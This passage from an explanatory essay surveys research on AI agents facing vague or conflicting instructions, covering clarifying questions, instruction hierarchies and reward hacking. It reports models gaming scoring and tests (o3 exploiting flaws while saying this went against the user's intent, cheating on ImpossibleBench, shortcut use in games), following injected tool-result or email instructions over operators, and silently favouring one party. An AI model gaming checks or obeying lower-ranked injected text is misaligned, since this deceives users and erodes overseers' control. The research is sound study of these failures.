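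When the words about tonsils were removed from a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another question, replacing the name of a fungus with "a fungus" reduced the score from 0.75 to 0.25. But vaguer wording didn't always lower the score. When a question about sodium hydroxide and zeolite mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", the agent worked out the likely materials and scored higher than it had with the original wording.

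The citations did not reveal the problem, because an answer about lungs can cite its sources accurately and still be useless to a surgeon who removes tonsils. In the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, about half of the cited documents in one and about 70% in the other supported the claims attached to them, whether or not the question was complete.

The agents' searches suggest that they fill gaps in a question with their own expectations. When questions were incomplete, fewer search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agent had read. The agents also switched more often between aspects of a topic and spent less effort narrowing any one of them down.

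Most of the time, the agents gave no sign of noticing the missing information. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13% to 18% of the questions that had lost all three kinds of information, and the two smaller agents did so on at most 2%. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Answers with a stated assumption often lost more points than answers without one, but this doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, because agents may have noticed the gap when it was large. A stated assumption also lets the reader see what went wrong, but the scores don't reflect this benefit.

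Someone who actually wanted a broad answer about the drug would have been happy with the answer about lungs. The scores measure distance from the original question, which nobody could reliably recover from the shorter version. This limits how well guessing can work and makes asking the user what they meant more valuable.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would be as tiresome as one that guessed everything. Decision theorists handle this with the *value of information*, which is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before acting. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of asking a question a as

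V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, o is the user's possible answer, y is the result the agent could produce, and U is how much the user would value that result. The first term is the best the agent can expect to do after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the best it can expect to do now. The agent should ask when the difference is larger than the burden of interrupting the user.

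Suppose an owner says "Clear the table" and leaves the room. A pile of papers sits among the dirty plates. From experience, the robot estimates a 90% chance that the owner wants to get rid of the papers. The values below are invented.

| What the robot does | Papers unwanted (90%) | Papers wanted (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them away | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Leaves them there | 0 | 10 | 1 |
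| Asks, then does the right thing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without asking, the robot's best choice is to throw the papers away, for an average of 4. With an answer, it can always get 10, so the question is worth 6. If calling the owner back costs 1, the robot should ask. If the owner is asleep and waking them costs 8, it shouldn't, and by these numbers it should throw the papers away. (A sensible robot would have a fourth option, which is to put them in a drawer until morning.)

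If there is a 99% chance that the papers are unwanted, throwing them away has an expected value of 9.4. Asking first would add only 0.6, which doesn't justify even a brief interruption.

A question can also be informative but have no value, because the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. The robot could ask which day the papers arrived, but if it would do the same thing with them either way, the value of asking is zero. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline. Asking which airlines the user likes would reveal something about them but wouldn't help with this choice, while asking when they have to arrive might.

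The formula's weakness is that it relies on the agent's own probability estimates. Suppose the true chance that the papers are unwanted is 90%, but an overconfident robot puts it at 99%. It doesn't ask, and it scores 4 on average when asking would have scored 9, after subtracting the penalty for interrupting. A robot that never considers that somebody might want the papers calculates that asking has no value. Telling an agent to ask whenever it is uncertain doesn't help if it isn't uncertain. The agents in AM-Bench that never asked about a missing prohibition may have had this problem.

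### Teaching a model to ask

M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions about images. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into details, and hid up to 15 of them. A language model then wrote a natural request from the remaining details. Another language model, which knew the full description, played the user and answered only what Qwen3-8B asked. Qwen3-8B could ask one question for each hidden detail, and its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description of the image.

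On new images, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. So the training taught the model to ask questions but didn't make it better at guessing.

Next, 76 people tried both versions over 456 rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained version, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The final image was also slightly closer to the photograph. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the questions raised the score by 0.016 with the trained version and 0.009 with the untrained one. The trained model's questions were about 20 words longer, and people's answers were longer by almost as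 much, so people read and wrote more in total even though they answered fewer questions.

Two features made the task easier than most real ones. Participants could look at what they wanted the whole time, which people furnishing a room often can't do. The assistant also didn't have to decide when to stop, because it kept asking questions until the person ended the session. When the trained model made that decision in tests with simulated users, it usually stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The reward didn't include a penalty for interrupting, so the model learned what to ask but got little practice in judging whether to ask.

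CLEAT addresses that second decision. During training, the system pauses at a point in a conversation and runs the rest of the task several times, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes not. If the average score is 0.7 with the question and 0.5 without it, the question was worth 0.2. A small separate model learns to predict these differences, and the finished agent asks only when the predicted difference is positive. The system keeps remeasuring the value of questions during training because it rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as the agent gets better at guessing.

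This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of travel-planning tasks from 26.7% without training to 63.7%. The best other method reached 50.5%. The researchers also tried choosing questions by how much they would reveal about the user. That did worse than choosing without such guidance in two of six settings, customer service for an airline and for a telephone company. All the users were simulated, so the tests may not show how much the questions would annoy real people.

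The formula also has a practical limit, because people can't answer every useful question. In a study of software bug reports by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), an agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs when it had the full reports and 23.7% when some information was missing. Error messages and similar details of the failure seemed to matter most, although the evidence for this ranking was thin. Users can usually supply an error message because they have seen it on their screen. They are much less likely to know the internal state of a cache, even if it would help the agent more.

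The researchers therefore trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions that were relevant to the repair and answerable. If a household robot asks its owner for the hall floor's coefficient of friction, the question addresses a real gap in its instructions, but the owner probably won't know the answer. Agents that used the trained model's questions fixed about 37% of the bugs, the same as with questions from GPT-5, but the trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. "Answerable" here meant that the answer appeared in the full report, so a real user might know more or less than the simulated one.

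## When agents understand instructions but do not follow them

A robot may ask a good question, receive a clear answer, and still not follow it. Suppose the owner says "Take the soup upstairs slowly." The robot has to understand what "slowly" means when carrying a full bowl up these stairs. It also has to recognise that it should take orders from the owner but not from a delivery driver shouting "Hurry up!" through the letterbox. Then it has to actually walk slowly, even if its training rewarded speed.

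Control by language therefore requires an agent to understand an instruction, recognize whose instructions take priority, and act on them. If any of these steps fails, the soup ends up on the stairs, but the remedies differ. Better wording and clarifying questions help a robot that misunderstood. A robot that obeyed the driver needs a better way to rank the people and texts it gets orders from, and one that learned to rush may need different training.

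### One stream of text

Leike and colleagues proposed a separate channel for instructions in 2018, which would make authority easier to recognise. A robot built that way would treat words from its owner's microphone as orders and everything its camera saw, including a sign reading "Hurry up", as part of its surroundings.

Language models blur this distinction. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's input as a single sequence of tokens. One stretch contains a privileged instruction, another may contain a conflicting instruction of lower rank, and the rest is the task and its context. The privileged stretch is usually the *system message*, written by the *operator* (the company or person that sets up the agent). The user's requests, the documents the agent opens and the results its tools return are all part of the same sequence.

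Markers show where each part of the input came from, but the same network processes every part. Developers therefore train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which usually ranks the system message above the user's messages and the user's messages above tool results. Because models learn this hierarchy through training, they can follow it in some situations and fail to in others.

An observation can also contain an instruction. An agent that opens an email containing the instruction "Forward this to everyone" has observed a request, and it relies solely on its training to recognize that the request didn't come from its owner.

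### When the operator and the user disagree

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking with conflicts simple enough for a program to check. In one, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and tested each combination twice, swapping which instruction went in the system message, for a total of 1,200 cases.

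The six models, all from 2024, met a single requirement 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user contradicted the system message, the models followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. They evidently understood the requirements, so most of the drop must come from how they handled the conflict. Larger models weren't reliably better; GPT-4o, for example, averaged 40.8%, slightly less than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

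Labelling the two requirements in the prompt and stating which took priority raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 20.3% to 76.8% and GPT-4o's from 47.0% to 71.4%. For both models, this guidance worked slightly better in the user's message than in the system message, which is unexpected if the system message is supposed to have more authority.

Zeng and colleagues found that they could restore the system message's influence by changing the model's internal activity. An attention head's output is a weighted sum:

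o = Σₜ αₜvₜ

Here vₜ is the information from position t and αₜ is the attention that position receives. The researchers looked for heads in which a conflicting, lower-ranked instruction contributed more to the model's next word than the system message did. In those heads, they multiplied vₜ by a number above 1 for the system message and by a number below 1 for the conflicting instruction. Three of the models from *Control Illusion* had followed the system message less than 18% of the time, and this change raised that to between 70% and 92%.

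So the models had taken in the operator's instruction but given it too little weight. However, this method needs somebody to mark which text should rank higher. In another test, Zeng and colleagues also successfully used it to weaken a demand attributed to a CEO in favour of one attributed to an intern. The method enforces whatever ranking people supply and doesn't help a model recognise who has authority.

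### Position, role and label

Unlike a user's request, a system message usually comes first, has a system role marker, and reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these differences by keeping each instruction's wording fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. They ran most of the models both with and without written-out reasoning, which made 26 settings.

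In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different style for the names in a file. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which ranks below the operator and the user in the usual hierarchy.

The order of the instructions had a large effect. When one message contained two conflicting instructions, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the same instructions arrived in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%.

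When later messages contradicted an operator's earlier instruction, most models usually did not follow the operator. Qwen 3 models followed the operator in 6% to 17% of these conflicts and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, while the two gpt-oss models did so in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the sources of its instructions, which probably explains much of the difference, although the model families differ in other ways too. The gpt-oss figures drop to 35% and 51% if replies that followed neither side are counted as not following the operator. That is a harsh way to count, because gpt-oss often asked a question instead of acting, which is a sensible response to contradictory instructions.

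Most of these instructions were single lines. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also placed them inside realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. The table shows how often some of the models followed the operator's line when it came first.

| Model | Bare instruction | Inside realistic text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, without reasoning | 47% | 15% |
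| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without reasoning | 4% | 20% |

The models that had been best at following the operator did so much less in realistic text, while some that had mostly ignored the operator improved a little. A test with bare instructions can therefore overstate how well a model will follow an operator's policy in a real prompt.

In realistic text, the models also tended to follow whichever line came later. In conflicts between the user, a tool result and a saved note, with the operator left out, they did so more than half the time in 25 of the 26 settings. Following the later line is often right, since a user who changes their mind expects the agent to follow the newer request. But a tool result that arrives after the user's request gets the same advantage. Still, with bare instructions and both orders pooled, every model followed the user more often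 than the tool result, though in some settings the difference could have been due to chance.

Putting an instruction in the system role sometimes seemed to make agents less likely to follow it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, agents in all 26 settings followed an operator's instruction less often when it was in a real system message than when it was labelled text in a user's message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system message also contained the tool descriptions, so these may have caused the drop instead of the system role. The drop didn't appear in tasks about output format, which had no such tools.

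Numbered priorities worked better, especially with reasoning. Among replies that obeyed one of the two instructions, Qwen3.5-122B followed the higher-priority one 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. No setting reached 95% when replies that obeyed neither instruction also counted as failures. These are all open models of small to moderate size, and the strongest commercial models may well rank instructions more reliably.

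### Two bosses of equal rank

Sometimes conflicting instructions have no ranking for the agent to learn. For example, two owners with equal authority might give a robot clear but opposite orders, one to keep the windows open and the other to keep them shut. A good assistant would tell the owners that they disagree.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal standing, such as representing both a buyer and a seller. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models recognised the conflict 72% of the time. When answering ordinary requests, they stated the conflict in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in 36%, and mentioned none in 42%. The direct question is easier because it suggests that there might be a conflict, so the gap doesn't prove that the models noticed the conflict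 whenever they failed to state it.

The models took one side in 45% of answers, offered a compromise in 30%, answered separately for each role in 23% and refused in 2%. According to the language model that scored them, 35% of the compromises also leaned towards one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of answers sided with the buyer and 14% with the seller. Someone relying on such a model to represent both parties would have no obvious reason to suspect that it favours one of them.

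Conflicts between ranked instructions are just as easy to miss. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, a search for key phrases found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one side mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

### Knowing that it isn't what the user wants

The clearest failures to follow instructions involve one user, one plain request, and an agent that can explain what the user meant. METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, describes several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 sometimes got a high score on a programming task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. After o3 planned one such exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

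METR then added instructions to one of the tasks, such as telling o3 to solve it as intended or not to cheat. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

This behaviour appeared in only 0.7% of runs across METR's larger collection of tasks, but o3 did it every time on one task in a smaller set. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its exploits to be what the user wanted, so those cases may be misunderstandings. The ten answers of "no" are harder to explain as misunderstandings, because o3 could describe the user's intention when asked but still acted against it.

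### What rewording changed

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that wording can make a huge difference or hardly any. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification must fail these tests, so a model that passes them has violated the specification.

The looser prompts told the model to write a program that met the specification and not to change the tests. The strictest also told it not to tailor the program just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the model end the task by flagging the problem for a person.

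| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter wording | Large codebases | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording | Large codebases | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the problem | Large codebases | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the problem | Large codebases | o3 | 49% | 12% |

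Vague requests account for some of what looks like disobedience. Some of the improvement on short problems probably came from a clearer request. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but it could not do both, and a reasonable programmer might have trusted the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise reports that coding agents exploited tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous.

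They don't account for the results on large codebases, where GPT-5 cheated in more than half of the tasks despite a strictly worded ban. Letting GPT-5 flag the problem helped, because it gave the model a legitimate alternative when it couldn't succeed honestly. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so it may not be a general remedy.

Later tests found the same partial effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. All five models used the shortcuts less often as the prompt went from stating only the rules, to telling the model to follow them, to explicitly forbidding exploits, but the rate didn't fall to zero. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini used the shortcuts less when told this.

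The models used shortcuts more often in harder games. After using a shortcut once in a series of games, a model almost always did so again, perhaps because it had already found the shortcut. Across 12 models and all games, the average rate of shortcut use was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A high rate doesn't always mean disobedience, because a model given only the rules of Wordle may have no indication that it shouldn't read a file containing the answer.

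Newer models may follow instructions better. *EvilGenie* found a downward trend in exploits over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the exploits had moved to harder tasks.

### How rewards compete with words

METR suggests that reinforcement learning makes any strategy that scores well more likely, including one that exploits the scoring. Developers also train models to follow instructions, but often in other settings. A user's programming task with an automatic score probably resembles the training for high scores more than the training to follow instructions.

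Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, comparing four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one of the eight test settings, a sales job, the model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

Exploits became more common after training in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in others, which fits the explanation, since the training included a lot of programming. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them. Explicitly banning exploits reduced them substantially but didn't eliminate them.

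A simplified calculation shows how a ban can work and still lose. In the kind of model that Bhalla and colleagues use to explain inoculation, training multiplies the odds of a behaviour:

odds after = odds before × exp(Δr/β)

Δr is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternative, and β again limits the effect of training. Suppose that before training, the odds of using a shortcut are 1 to 4 without a ban and 1 to 99 with one. If Δr is 1 and β is 0.2, training multiplies both odds by about 148. The model then uses the shortcut 97% of the time without the ban and 60% of the time with it, even though it understands the ban as well as before.

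This assumes that training raises the odds equally with and without the ban, which depends on the wording of the training prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompt mentioned a loophole in the tests. Two Qwen models exploited it nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost stopped when the researchers removed that text. The models had apparently learned from the reward to exploit tests when the prompt mentions a loophole, rather than to exploit tests in general. This is another case of inoculation prompting, so the habit may return if a later prompt resembles the training one.

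Developers can also penalise every exploit they detect. METR warns that this may teach a model to exploit the scoring in less visible ways, and prefers that developers fix the scoring itself. Otherwise the reward keeps contradicting the instruction, much as a few examples favouring profit overrode the trading charter.

### Four ways to stop a car

Better comprehension won't help if an agent does not accept an instruction's authority or does not act on it, and may even reduce a person's direct control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates this in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

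| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | When and where to stop |
| Interpreted | Pulls over at the first safe place | That the car stops soon |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop | That some need should be met |
| Delegated | Drives to a gym without being asked, because exercise would do the passenger good | Nothing about this trip |

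Nobody wants a car that takes instructions literally on a motorway, and most passengers who ask to stop would be happy with the rest stop if the car had guessed their meaning correctly. But a passenger who feels sick, or has just seen a friend by the road, wants to stop now. As the car gets better at guessing what people usually mean, it relies more on its guess and less on their words. This gives passengers more control when their wishes are ordinary, but those with unusual wishes may struggle to get the car to do what they ask.

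The opposing view is that an agent that understands intentions is easier to correct. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn concepts such as cooperation and fairness through broad experience, and that people could then teach it their goals with much less effort. METR similarly describes the hope that if a model can recognise unwanted behaviour, developers can train it to stop. A passenger's wish to stay in charge is also an intention, so a self-driving car that understands people should realise that a second, sharper "Stop!" means immediately. A car that took commands literally would need exact instructions every time.

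An agent that understands language is easier to correct, but it still has to accept the correction. o3 could recognise that its plan wasn't what the user wanted, yet telling it not to cheat barely changed what it did. METR also doubts that training will easily remove this behaviour, because models from several developers showed it even though the developers had commercial reasons to prevent it.

The dispute is therefore about whether an agent that understands people's wishes also defers to them when they conflict with its own plan. A designer can combine different kinds of control. The car could interpret ordinary requests generously but obey an emergency button literally, provided the button works regardless of what the car infers about why somebody pressed it.
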